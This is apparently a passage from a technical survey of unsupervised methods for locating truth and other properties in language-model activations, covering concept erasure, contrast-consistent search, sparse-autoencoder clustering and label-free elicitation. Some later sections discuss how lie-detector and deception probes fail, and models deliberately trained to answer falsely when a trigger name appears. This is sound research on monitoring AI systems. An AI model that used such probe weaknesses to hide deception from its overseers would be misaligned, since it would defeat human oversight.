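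Language can dominate in the same way. Fan and colleagues embedded summaries of Swiss court decisions in German and French, and the first principal component separated the two languages almost exactly. With E5-base, a summary's nearest neighbour was its translation only 18% of the time before they erased language and 75% of the time after. Across their datasets of paired texts, erasure helped more where the first component accounted for more of the variance (correlation 0.79), as expected if that component usually represents the confound. They also tried deleting leading principal components, which requires no labels. This improved results less consistently and, unlike LEACE, made the embeddings perform worse on standard benchmarks.

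The method can remove only what the researcher has labelled. Fan and colleagues tried generating the labels automatically, but this didn't improve their results. Erasing the source also didn't help with a set of English news articles from dozens of outlets, many of which contributed only a few texts. Cluster-Norm needs no labels, but it removes only the properties that shape its clusters.

Equal averages do not remove every trace of a property either. The topic-by-label coordinate from the earlier example averages zero for both topics, so erasing topic from the activations does not remove that coordinate, which still separates the topics in the pair differences. A researcher who combines erasure with contrast pairs should therefore erase topic after subtracting rather than before. A topic-by-truth coordinate would remain even then, because in a balanced sample its average in the pair differences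 is zero for both topics.

### What erasure does to a correlated target

So far, topic and truth have been independent. Suppose instead that 80% of the geography answers are correct and only 20% of the cooking answers are. Guessing an answer's topic from whether it is correct would then be right 80% of the time. A linear classifier could do this if LEACE left the truth coordinate at 1 and −1, so LEACE has to change that coordinate too. The average geography text lies at 5 on the topic axis and 0.6 on the truth axis, and the average cooking text lies at −5 and −0.6. To make these averages equal, LEACE shifts every geography text by −0.6 on the truth axis and every cooking text by +0.6.

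| Text | Share of sample | Truth coordinate before | Truth coordinate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geography, correct | 40% | 1 | 0.4 |
| Geography, incorrect | 10% | −1 | −1.6 |
| Cooking, correct | 10% | 1 | 1.6 |
| Cooking, incorrect | 40% | −1 | −0.4 |

The variance along the truth axis falls from 1 to 0.64, so the variance from a remaining confound can more easily exceed it. The most common texts have also moved towards the boundary at zero, and with noise of 0.25, about 5% of them now fall on the wrong side. If 95% of the geography answers and 5% of the cooking answers were correct, the variance would fall to 0.19 and about a third of the common texts would be on the wrong side.

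Erasing a confound removes little information about the target when the two are weakly correlated or when the target can be predicted from many other features. Belrose and colleagues erased gender from BERT's activations for short biographies. Classifiers could then do no better than chance at predicting a person's gender, but accuracy on profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%, even though many professions are mostly male or mostly female.

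*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that this conflict is unavoidable when a confound and a target are correlated. No erasure can then keep a linear signal for the target, remove the confound from the sample as a whole, and also remove it among texts with the same target value. In the table above, for example, correct answers about geography are at 0.4 and correct answers about cooking are at 1.6, so the truth axis now contains information about topic that it lacked before.

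Their alternative measures the difference between geography and cooking separately among correct and incorrect answers, and erases only those differences. In our example both differences lie along the topic axis, so erasing them doesn't shrink the difference between correct and incorrect answers. He and colleagues tested this on image embeddings of 19,237 chest X-rays. The target was a collapsed lung and the confound was a chest tube, a common treatment for it. The lung was collapsed in 88% of the images with a tube and in 11% of those without. Ordinary LEACE made a collapsed lung harder for linear classifiers to detect, and the new version recovered most of this loss.

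A related method, from *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025), erases the confound from the whole sample but keeps the covariance between the activations and the target. It tended to preserve accuracy better than earlier methods when the target and confound were highly correlated.

Both repairs require labels for the target as well as the confound, but only to fit the erasure, which can then be applied to unlabelled texts. A researcher could fit it on easy questions with known answers and apply it to hard ones. This assumes that the model represents the target and the confound in the same way for easy and hard questions.

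### A description in words

Many researchers can describe the property they are looking for more easily than they can label examples of it. Some embedding models accept a text along with an instruction, such as "represent the topic", and return a vector that depends on both. The same texts could then be grouped by topic with one instruction and by location with another.

*Lend Me Your Eyes* (2026) describes a test of exactly this. It embeds the same news articles twice, once with a question about their topic and once with a question about their location, and runs k-means each time. The V-measure of a clustering is 1 if the clusters match the labels exactly and 0 if they contain no information about them. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the two results:

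score = 2 × V_topic × V_location / (V_topic + V_location)

An embedding that ignored the question might score 0.8 on topic and 0.1 on location. The ordinary average would be 0.45, but the harmonic mean is only 0.18, so a model has to follow both questions to score well.

Recent work has improved how well embeddings follow instructions. *PromptEmbedder* (2026) reports an average score of 44.37 across clustering and two kinds of similarity task, using a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Prompt-tuning, an established method that also leaves the model's weights unchanged, averages 36.71. *Don't Reinvent the Wheel* (2025) uses less compute by adapting the output of generic embedding models to each instruction.

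Even when an embedding model is told which property to represent, the clusters can still follow the content of the texts. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) asked a model to represent 1,000 written solutions to school maths problems by their style of step-by-step reasoning, then clustered the results. The three clusters were about time, money and counting objects, one each. Embeddings made without any instruction had produced nearly the same groups. When they asked for film descriptions to be grouped by how the characters were described, the clusters still followed genre. The embedding model in these tests dates from 2023, so newer ones may do better.

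A researcher studying a GPT-type model could try something similar by placing a question about the property before each text. But naming the property does not guarantee that it will dominate. When Canavan and colleagues asked whether political statements were accurate, most methods tracked political stance instead.

Goal-driven clustering avoids vectors altogether. Wang, Shang and Zhong (2023), in *Goal-Driven Explainable Clustering via Language Descriptions*, start from a collection and a written goal, for example to group comments on automatic summaries by what the commenter disliked. The procedure has three steps:

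1. Show a language model some of the texts and the goal, and ask it for a list of possible clusters, each with a one-sentence description.
2. Have a model decide, for every text and every description, whether the text fits.
3. Choose the set of descriptions that covers as many texts as possible with as little overlap as possible.

Length or topic can't dominate the clusters just because they account for much of the variance in the activations, since the procedure never measures distances between activations. Each cluster also comes with a description that a person can check. However, the clusters reflect a language model's judgements about the texts, so they don't show which distinctions exist in the activations of the model under study. The method is also of little use for finding out what a model represents as true, because the second step would rely on a model's own answers about which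 statements are true.

### A chosen subset of learned features

Jiang and colleagues' own method lets the researcher choose what to compare after the model has processed the texts. It uses a sparse autoencoder, which rebuilds each activation from a few of its learned features:

a = f(W₁x + b₁), and then x ≈ W₂a + b₂

Here x is the activation of one token and a is a much longer list of numbers, one per feature. Training penalises the network for using many features at once, so nearly all the entries of a are zero for any token. The features with nonzero entries often correspond to something recognisable, such as mentions of dogs. Jiang and colleagues used an autoencoder with 65,536 features, trained on layer 50 of Llama 3.3 70B. A language model had labelled most of the features after comparing phrases that activated each one with phrases that did not.

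To cluster by reasoning style, they kept only the 500 features whose labels were most similar to the phrase "step by step reasoning". They recorded which of these features were active anywhere in each text. The similarity of two texts was the number of features active in both, divided by the number active in at least one. Spectral clustering on these similarities gave three new groups of maths solutions. One group used words like "first" and "then", another used connectives like "so" and "since", and the third went straight through the calculations.

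These groups barely showed up in an ordinary embedding. Jiang and colleagues measured how tightly each group clustered in that embedding compared with a random group of texts, where a more negative score means a tighter cluster. The groups based on reasoning style scored between −2 and −4, while the embedding's own clusters scored between −16 and −46. Reasoning style therefore seems to account for little of the variation in the embedding, and an analyst who relied on the embedding would have missed these groups.

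The groups were not always clear-cut, though. Jiang and colleagues asked a language model to assign each text to a cluster using only the clusters' descriptions. Its assignments matched the original clusters for 55–75% of the texts in the three reasoning groups. For film descriptions grouped by how they presented their characters, agreement ranged from 17% to 71% across five clusters, compared with the 20% expected from random assignment. The method did better on 960 artificial news paragraphs that varied independently in topic, sentiment, writing style and focus on past, present or future. It recovered each of these properties more precisely than the embeddings, which kept grouping the paragraphs by topic.

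Jiang and colleagues could not find a selection of features that reproduced the sentiment or emotion labels on tweets. Their proposed explanation is that every active feature counts equally, so a property can dominate by having many features, though no longer by having a large variance. Suppose an autoencoder has learned 20 features for different kinds of sadness and two for surprise. Two sad tweets that activate different sadness features have a similarity of zero, the same as a sad tweet and a surprised one. The clustering may then separate grief from loneliness before it separates sadness from surprise.

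The selection also depends on the labels, so a feature with a misleading label can let a confound back in. The method can't use a property that the autoencoder did not learn as a feature. Jiang and colleagues' autoencoder was trained on conversations with chatbots, so it may have fewer useful features for other kinds of text.

### A few labels for the target

Labels for part of the sample can steer the analysis directly towards the target. The weakest kind is a must-link constraint, which records that two texts belong to the same group but not which group. Such a constraint could link two reviews with the same star rating, or two paraphrases of one statement, which are either both true or both false even if nobody knows which.

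The obvious way to use the links is to run k-means as usual but forbid it to separate linked texts. This does surprisingly little. In the 32-text example, suppose a share s of a larger, balanced sample consists of linked pairs. The two texts in each pair are both correct or both incorrect, and they are opposite in the other four properties. K-means can still split the unlinked texts by topic and place each linked pair wherever it fits best. This reduces the average squared error by

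25(1 − s)² + s²

while a split by truth reduces it by 1. With half of the texts in linked pairs, the first figure is still 6.5. A split by truth becomes the better one only when more than 92% of the texts are in linked pairs.

The links are much more useful for showing which directions to ignore. Anything that differs between two linked texts cannot be the target, so the differences within linked pairs can serve as a background sample, as in contrastive PCA. Suppose we randomly link correct texts with correct ones, and incorrect texts with incorrect ones. With noise of 0.25 on each coordinate, the differences have a variance of about 50 for topic and 0.125 for truth. The ratio of a property's variance in the full sample to its variance in the differences is about 0.5 for topic, label, length and sentiment, but 8.5 for truth.

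This works only if the linked texts differ in the confounds. If the links were paraphrases, which share a topic, the variance of topic in their differences would be only 0.125, from noise. The ratio for topic would then be about 200, far above the ratio for truth, and the analysis would return topic.

If the researcher knows which texts are correct, the simplest step is to subtract the average activation of the incorrect texts from that of the correct ones. The theorem behind LEACE is a good reason to start here, because a linear classifier can beat guessing only if these two averages differ. With only a few labelled texts, however, the averages will also differ by chance in everything else. With ten correct and ten incorrect texts, the truth coordinates of the two averages differ by 2, but their topic coordinates typically differ by about 5 × √(2/10) = 2.2. Because topic has a size of 5,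 it contributes about 11 to a text's position along the resulting vector, while truth contributes 2. Sorting the remaining texts along the vector would mostly sort them by topic. The researcher would need about 300 labelled texts of each kind before topic typically contributed no more than truth.

In the example, it helps a lot to whiten the activations first, using the covariance from all the unlabelled texts. Every property then has the same size, so topic contributes about 0.45 and truth still contributes 2. In a real model, whitening helps less or not at all, because it also enlarges thousands of minor variations. With 4,096 dimensions and the same 20 labels, these would together contribute around 29. It would be safer to choose correct and incorrect texts that match in topic, length and any other confound the researcher can identify, so that chance differences in those properties disappear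 from the averages.

With enough labels, this becomes an ordinary linear probe and clustering is unnecessary. Any errors in the labels also affect the probe, which is why Burns and colleagues avoided using labels.

### Comparing the methods

The table includes contrast pairs for comparison.

| What the researcher supplies | Method | What it removes or ignores | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
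| Two versions of each text | Contrast pairs | Whatever has the same effect on both versions | Properties that change along with the target, or that alter the effect of the answer label |
| A background sample that doesn't vary in the target | Contrastive PCA | Directions that vary as much in the background | Other properties missing from the background take over; several values of α give plausible clusters |
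| Labels for the confound | LEACE | Differences between the confound's group averages | Unlabelled confounds remain; a correlated target loses some of its signal |
| An instruction | Instructed embeddings | Ideally, everything the instruction doesn't mention | Content can dominate despite the instruction |
| A written goal | Goal-driven clustering | Distinctions unrelated to the goal | The clusters reflect a language model's judgements, not the activations under study |
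| A phrase for selecting features | Sparse-autoencoder clustering | Features with unrelated labels | Misleading labels; properties with many features outweigh those with few |
| Pairs of texts that belong together | Constrained clustering | Directions that vary within the pairs | A confound that never varies within the pairs takes over |
| A few labels for the target | Difference of averages | Properties that are balanced between the labelled groups | Chance differences in a small sample; errors in the labels |

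## Can a cluster be shown to stand for the intended property?

All of these methods return groups, whether or not the groups match the property the researcher wanted. Without reliable labels to check the groups against, the researcher needs another reason to believe that a cluster stands for truth rather than a confound. For CCS, that reason was originally a logical argument.

### The argument from consistency

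Burns and colleagues reasoned roughly as follows:

1. Truth is consistent under negation. If "Yes" is the correct answer to a question, "No" is incorrect, so the probabilities of the two sum to one.
2. Few other features of a language model are consistent in this way.
3. A direction that gives consistent and confident probabilities therefore probably represents truth.

The demand for confidence also has a logical basis in the law of excluded middle, which holds that every statement is either true or false. For clear-cut questions, hardly anyone would dispute that truth is consistent. The claim that few other features are consistent is weaker, because a probe can also respond to a property of the question in combination with the answer label. The 32-text example seems to support the claim, since topic, length and sentiment are the same in both texts of a pair and so fail the consistency condition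 badly, but these are properties of the question alone.

### Two theorems

Farquhar and colleagues proved that the claim is false if we put no limits on the probe. For their first theorem, take any yes-no property of a question, such as whether it contains the letter "k". Let h be 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't, and define a probe by

p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h

The two probabilities always sum to one, and one of them is always zero. The consistency and confidence terms of the CCS loss are therefore both zero, the lowest possible value. The probe's answer to the question is the average ½[h + 1 − (1 − h)], which equals h, so it answers "Yes" to exactly the questions that contain a "k".

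The second theorem covers imperfect probes. For any probe and any list of desired answers, another probe gives all those answers and has exactly the same loss. The new probe keeps the original's probabilities wherever they already give the desired answer, and replaces both probabilities with one minus their value everywhere else.

Suppose a probe outputs 0.9 for "Are cats mammals? Yes" and 0.2 for "Are cats mammals? No". The altered probe outputs 0.1 and 0.8, which is the wrong answer. Each pair's sum differs from 1 by 0.1, so both probes have a consistency loss of 0.01. The original confidence loss differs between them, at 0.04 for the right answer and 0.01 for the wrong one, because it is low only when one of the probabilities is near 0. For the same reason, a probe that outputs a constant has its lowest total loss at 0.4, not 0.5. Farquhar and colleagues instead use the smallest distance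 from either probability to 0 or 1, which makes the confidence loss 0.01 for both probes.

### What a linear probe can express

The theorems show that such probes exist, but Farquhar and colleagues concede that training might not find them and that a linear probe might not be able to express them.

In the 32-text example, there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 ways to answer the 16 questions, and by the first theorem each has a probe with zero loss. But a linear probe on the centred activations can get close to zero loss for only two of them, the correct answers and their exact reverse, because truth is the only coordinate that changes sign within a pair. Adding the topic-by-label coordinate raises the number to four, because a linear probe can then also split the questions by topic.

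With 1,000 questions and real activations of 4,096 numbers each, a linear probe has more weights to adjust than outputs to match, so it can usually fit any set of answers with almost no loss, provided they include at least one "Yes" and one "No". A probe fitted to arbitrary answers would fail on new questions, so computing its loss on pairs left out of the training would expose it. But this check would not expose a probe that had found a combination the model itself represents, as Chinchilla apparently did with the label and "Banana" or "Shed". How much the theorems matter in practice therefore depends on how many such combinations a model represents.

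Farquhar and colleagues compare their result with one from *Challenging common assumptions in the unsupervised learning of disentangled representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2019). A disentangled representation has a separate number for each factor behind the data, such as the colour and the size of an object in a picture. The 2019 result suggests that no method can identify these factors without supervision. For example, if colour and size are independent, follow bell curves and have the same variance, their scatter plot is a round cloud. The cloud looks the same after any rotation, so you can't tell from it which axes are colour and size.

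In both cases, many answers fit the data equally well, so choosing between them requires something other than the data. Contrast pairs supply some extra information, because their author knows that truth changes within each pair, but the theorems show that this is not enough by itself. They don't settle whether more informative pairs would be enough, such as the ones in Joshi and colleagues' proof, where different properties change in different pairs.

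### Can the candidates be listed?

Farquhar and colleagues discuss a reply from Burns. Burns grants that a model has other truth-like features but argues that there are only a few, so a researcher could list them all and pick out the one that represents the model's knowledge.

Choosing the right candidate might take very few labels. If each question splits the remaining candidates evenly, ten known answers are enough to narrow 1,024 candidates to one. It is harder to choose between two candidates that agree on every question people can check, such as one for what is true and one for what well-informed people believe. Questions too hard for people might separate them. On these questions, a direction for human belief should give probabilities near 0.5, while a direction for the model's own knowledge should still give confident ones if the model has learned the answer.

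Farquhar and colleagues doubt that the list would be short. A model can predict internet text better if it represents what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe, and what follows from various superstitions. Each of these sets of beliefs can be about as consistent as the truth, so stricter consistency conditions would not remove them. Confidence on hard questions would not identify the truth either, since many people are confident about things nobody knows.

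Nobody seems to have counted these features. A model may compute a particular celebrity's opinion only when the text mentions that person, which would keep the list short for ordinary questions. The experiments with Alice don't settle this, because the prompt introduced her.

Canavan and colleagues tried something close to Burns's proposal. They took 128 or 256 principal components of the pair differences as candidates and scored each one on an easy, labelled task of comparing numbers. They then added the candidates together, giving much more weight to those with high scores. A component that ranked every number comparison correctly got about 148 times the weight of one at chance. Combining components helped on the political statements, but on the mix of maths solutions and political opinions, the weighted combination was not especially good at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones.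 One possible reason is that the weak components diluted the strong ones. If one component were perfect and the other 255 were at chance, the perfect one would have only 37% of the total weight.

### Transfer to other tasks

A direction's accuracy on the dataset that produced it is the easiest evidence to collect, but on film reviews it cannot distinguish truth from sentiment. The statement "the sentiment of this review is positive" is true exactly when the review is favourable, so the truth labels and the sentiment labels are identical. Any split of the IMDB reviews therefore has the same accuracy on both.

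Other tasks can help distinguish truth from tone, since tone has no bearing on whether cats are mammals. The CCS probe that Burns and colleagues trained on Amazon reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy on other datasets. Only two of their ten datasets are about sentiment, so a probe that got all of those right and guessed on the rest would have averaged 60% at most. Some tasks also used different answer words, so the probe can't have depended on "positive" and "negative" alone. Tone might help a little with choosing the end of a story, but on COPA, the direction that seemed to track good and bad events barely beat chance.

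The transfer result does not rule out a confound that all ten tasks share. In each task, the correct answer is also the one most people would give, and often the more likely continuation of the text.

TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people get wrong, is better suited to separating truth from common belief. But the 63% that CCS scored on it in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* could reflect either one. A probe that tracked common belief might agree with the truth only 37% of the time, and since researchers usually report the better of the two ways to assign "true" and "false" to a probe's outputs, 37% would appear as 63%.

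### Random probes

Choosing the better assignment also makes 50% too low a baseline. Guessing then averages 52% on 400 test questions and 54% on 100.

Roger (2023), in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, used a more demanding baseline, a probe with random weights, which Farquhar and colleagues adopted as their floor. A random probe learns nothing from the data, but it can still do far better than guessing if the contrast pairs have already removed most of the unrelated variation. In the 32-text example, the centred pair differences vary only along the truth axis, so any direction not exactly perpendicular to it gives 100% accuracy. With noise of 0.25 on each of the five coordinates, a random direction still averages about 90%. If the same noise affected 4,096 coordinates, the average would drop to about 53%. The random baseline therefore measures the accuracy due to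 the pairs alone, and training accounts for any accuracy above it.

CCS sometimes did well even when Burns and colleagues trained it on a single contrast pair, although its accuracy varied a lot between datasets. Very many directions satisfy the loss on one pair, so the loss can hardly have singled out truth. More likely, the difference between the two activations in a typical pair already points partly towards truth.

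Roger also built several different probes that all had low loss and high accuracy, which makes it doubtful that CCS finds a unique truth direction. The model may spread information about truth over many directions, or it may have several truth-like features that agree on the test questions. Accuracy on those questions doesn't distinguish these two cases.

Farquhar and colleagues compared the individual answers of CCS and PCA as well as their accuracy. If two methods were each right 80% of the time and made their errors independently, they would agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the questions. In every case, CCS and PCA agreed more often than independent errors would predict, which suggests that the consistency condition has little effect on the result. Some extra agreement is unsurprising, however, because both methods probably get many of the same hard questions wrong.

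### Negated statements

A sharper test is to take a direction found with plain statements, such as "Paris is in France", and apply it to their negations, such as "Paris is not in France". The two statements should fall on opposite sides if the direction represents truth, but on the same side if it represents the association between Paris and France.

The analyst has to use the plain statements to decide which side means "true", then keep that assignment for the negated ones. An association direction would then score 100% on plain statements and 0% on negated ones. If the analyst instead chose the better assignment for each set separately, the direction would score 100% on both, and the analyst would miss the error the test was meant to catch. Farquhar and colleagues took this precaution in their company experiment by using only the texts about other topics to fix the assignment.

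Bürger and colleagues' results show that even probes trained with labels can fail this test. In *Still no lie detector for language models* (2025), Levinstein and Herrmann examined CCS and a probe trained with labels. They found that CCS sometimes learned features uncorrelated with truth, and they argue that consistency alone can't guarantee that a method has identified truth.

Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, built negation into the measurement itself. Their target is whether a statement is harmful or safe, not whether it is true. They pair each harmful statement with a safe one, made either by negating it or by rewording it, and end both with "Yes" and with "No". A CCS probe then gives four probabilities: s⁺ and s⁻ for the safe statement with "Yes" and "No", and h⁺ and h⁻ for the harmful one. From these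 they compute two scores:

Contradiction Index = s⁺h⁺ + s⁻h⁻

Polar Consistency = ±½[(s⁺ − h⁻)² + (s⁻ − h⁺)²]

The Contradiction Index is high if the probe accepts both statements or rejects both. Polar Consistency is near zero if the probe accepts one statement as strongly as it rejects the other. It is negative if the probe favours the safe statement with one ending and the harmful statement with the other. Most of the values below are illustrations from the paper; the row for a constant probe follows from the formulas.

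| Probe | s⁺ | s⁻ | h⁺ | h⁻ | Polar Consistency | Contradiction Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts the safe statement | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.89 | 0.001 | 0.17 |
| Accepts the harmful statement | 0.14 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.003 | 0.20 |
| Outputs 0.5 throughout | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Accepts both | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.84 | 0.46 | −0.21 | 0.74 |

The constant probe has perfect Polar Consistency, so that score means little without the other. The probes in the top two rows give opposite answers but have almost the same scores, so the scores measure coherence, not which statement the model accepts.

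Sadiekh and colleagues applied the method to 16 models with up to 9 billion parameters. As a control, they replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". In the larger models, this replacement changed Polar Consistency by 0.274 and the Contradiction Index by 0.322 on average. Switching between negated and reworded pairs changed them by only 0.030 and 0.073. The probes were not simply detecting the word "not", because it appeared in 53% of the harmful statements and 48% of the safe ones. A probe that did so would be about 53% accurate.

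The control shows that the scores depend on the meaning of "not", but many properties other than the intended one also depend on that meaning. Negating an insult makes a sentence kinder as well as safer, so a probe that tracked whether the statement's tone matched the answer could also pass the test. The analysis also included only cases where the probe reached at least 62.5% accuracy, and selecting those cases requires labels.

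### The wording of the prompt

If a direction represents what a model knows, rewording the prompt should not change the results much. Farquhar and colleagues tested this on TruthfulQA with three plausible prompts. The first was a plain question about whether an answer was true or false. The second added instructions to read each question literally and avoid common myths, and the third attributed those instructions to a Professor Smith. With Chinchilla, the two longer prompts gave better accuracy than the plain one, especially for PCA and k-means, and true and false answers formed clearer clusters. The differences were less systematic in the instruction-trained T5, and the original T5 mostly stayed at chance.

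Burns and colleagues had reported that CCS was less sensitive to wording than the models' own answers. Across an average of nine prompts per dataset, its accuracy had a standard deviation of 3.2 points, compared with 6.1 for calibrated zero-shot answers. Both findings can hold, because Burns and colleagues trained each probe on all the prompts together, which favours a direction that works for all of them, and their prompts mostly rephrased the task instead of telling the model how to approach it.

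A method can be sensitive to the prompt and still have found the right feature. An instruction to avoid myths may lead the model to evaluate an answer that it would otherwise only process as text, so its activations would carry more information about truth. In practice, though, the researcher has to choose a prompt, and the natural way to find the best one is to check accuracy against labels.

### Data in which a confound opposes truth

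If a confound is balanced so that it is uncorrelated with truth, a probe that tracks the confound will score 50%, the same as a probe that tracks nothing. Making the correlation negative distinguishes the two. For example, if the true statement is the less likely one in 90% of cases, a probe that responds only to how likely a statement is will score 10%, while a probe that tracks nothing will still score 50%.

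*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) describes three datasets of this kind. In one, earlier examples in the prompt make the model more likely to answer the next question incorrectly than correctly, so true answers are less likely than false ones. In the other two, truth conflicts with what the character being played believes and with compliance, respectively. The researchers built the datasets to explain why many lie-detecting probes missed false statements from characters who hold false beliefs. They point out that the usual training data does not separate the beliefs of a model's default assistant from those of other characters. This problem fits Farquhar and colleagues' worry about the number of truth-like features, and it affects probes trained with labels as well as clusters.

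Probes can also flag texts that lack the intended property. *Position* (2026), a critique of the evidence in research on deceptive models, tested deception probes on honest texts that look deceptive, such as sarcasm, a game in which only wrong answers count, a medieval peasant's view of the world, and a translation of someone else's lie. The probes often had high false positive rates, which suggests that they respond more to a text's surface or framing than to an intention to deceive.

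Steering a model along the direction gives a different kind of evidence, but the result is hard to interpret whether steering succeeds or fails. *Position* notes that a feature can predict a behaviour without causing it, so a feature that fails to steer the model may still be useful for detection. Successful steering doesn't establish what a direction represents, as Marks and Tegmark's direction for likely text showed.

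Researchers can also train a model so that they know in advance where its answers differ from its knowledge. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2023) uses the models that err when "Bob" is in the prompt. Standard anomaly-detection methods could identify when such a model was not tracking the truth, without any labelled examples. These models are useful because a probe for the model's output and a probe for the truth get different scores. However, this separation comes from deliberate training, and a model that gives false answers for other reasons may represent the truth differently.

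### Labels that predict one another

Newer methods leave the activations aside and have the model label the texts itself. The method that beat CCS in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), searches for a set of labels with a high score:

U = α × Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled texts) − contradictions

Here yᵢ is the label of text xᵢ, P is the probability that the model assigns to it after reading the other texts with their labels, and α is a weight. Two different answers to the same maths problem both labelled "true" would count as a contradiction. The search works like this:

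1. Label a few texts at random, typically eight.
2. Pick another text and give it the label that the model finds most probable.
3. Change labels where necessary to remove contradictions.
4. Keep the result if the score rises. If it falls, keep it only with some probability, which shrinks as the search goes on.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then train the model on the final labels.

The table compares the percentage accuracy of Llama models trained on these labels with that of models trained on other labels. The reference labels are correct answers, except for chatbot replies, where they are individual crowdworkers' judgements.

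| Task | ICM labels | Reference labels | GPT-4o's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths solutions | 77.0 | 78.1 | 75.1 |
| Common misconceptions | 90.9 | 92.0 | 81.9 |
| Chatbot replies | 68.0 | 65.5 | 65.2 |
| Which blogger is male | 79.7 | 80.5 | 77.0 |

These results are relevant to the worry that an unlabelled method can only recover what people would say. Human judges identified the male blogger just 60% of the time, and people often get the questions about misconceptions wrong. The method also removes the need to decide which group is which, because its labels are the words "true" and "false", whose meanings the model already represents.

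A version of the theorems still applies to ICM. If the only rule is that two answers to a question can't both be true, a great many labellings satisfy it. The rule mainly prevents the search from giving every text the same label. Without it, accuracy on the misconceptions fell only moderately, but on chatbot replies the search almost always gave every reply the same label. ICM selects a concept by how well the labels predict one another, so the result depends on which concept is most salient to the model, which is why the method failed on the poems about the sun.

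*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical account of this dependence. It treats coherence as a preference for labellings that have a short description under the pretrained model, meaning those to which the model assigns high probability. This preference protects against overfitting when labels are few. But the paper describes the whole procedure as semi-supervised, which means it also has some labels to fit. Preferring simple concepts can reduce the number of labels needed, but it can't determine which simple concept someone intended.

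In another experiment, models trained on ICM's labels did better than models trained on equally accurate labels with random errors. The errors in ICM's labels are therefore probably not random, and may follow from how the model represents correctness. This helps when that representation is close to the truth, but otherwise the labels will be consistent with each other and wrong, without the scattered errors that could reveal the problem.

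Canavan and colleagues did not test ICM or any other method that fine-tunes the model, so it is unknown how ICM would do on their datasets. The closest method they tested was bootstrapped prompting, in which the model labels examples and then uses those labels as a prompt to label more. *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, an earlier paper by Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, including some of the same researchers, compared ICM with simpler methods like this to find out which parts of ICM matter. Bootstrapping gave similar accuracy with much less compute. In the tests by Canavan and colleagues, bootstrapped prompting tracked stance on the political statements, but on the news comments it was the only method that did not track toxicity.

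Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures can go unnoticed, because people would use these methods where they have no labels to reveal a mistake. But a researcher could run a check without labels on data like the political statements in their study, by running a method once with a question about accuracy and once with a question about stance, then comparing the two sets of groups. If the sets are nearly identical, the question probably has little effect on the grouping, unless the left-wing statements in the sample are also the accurate ones. If they differ, the wording has had some effect, but either set could still reflect a third property that neither question was about.
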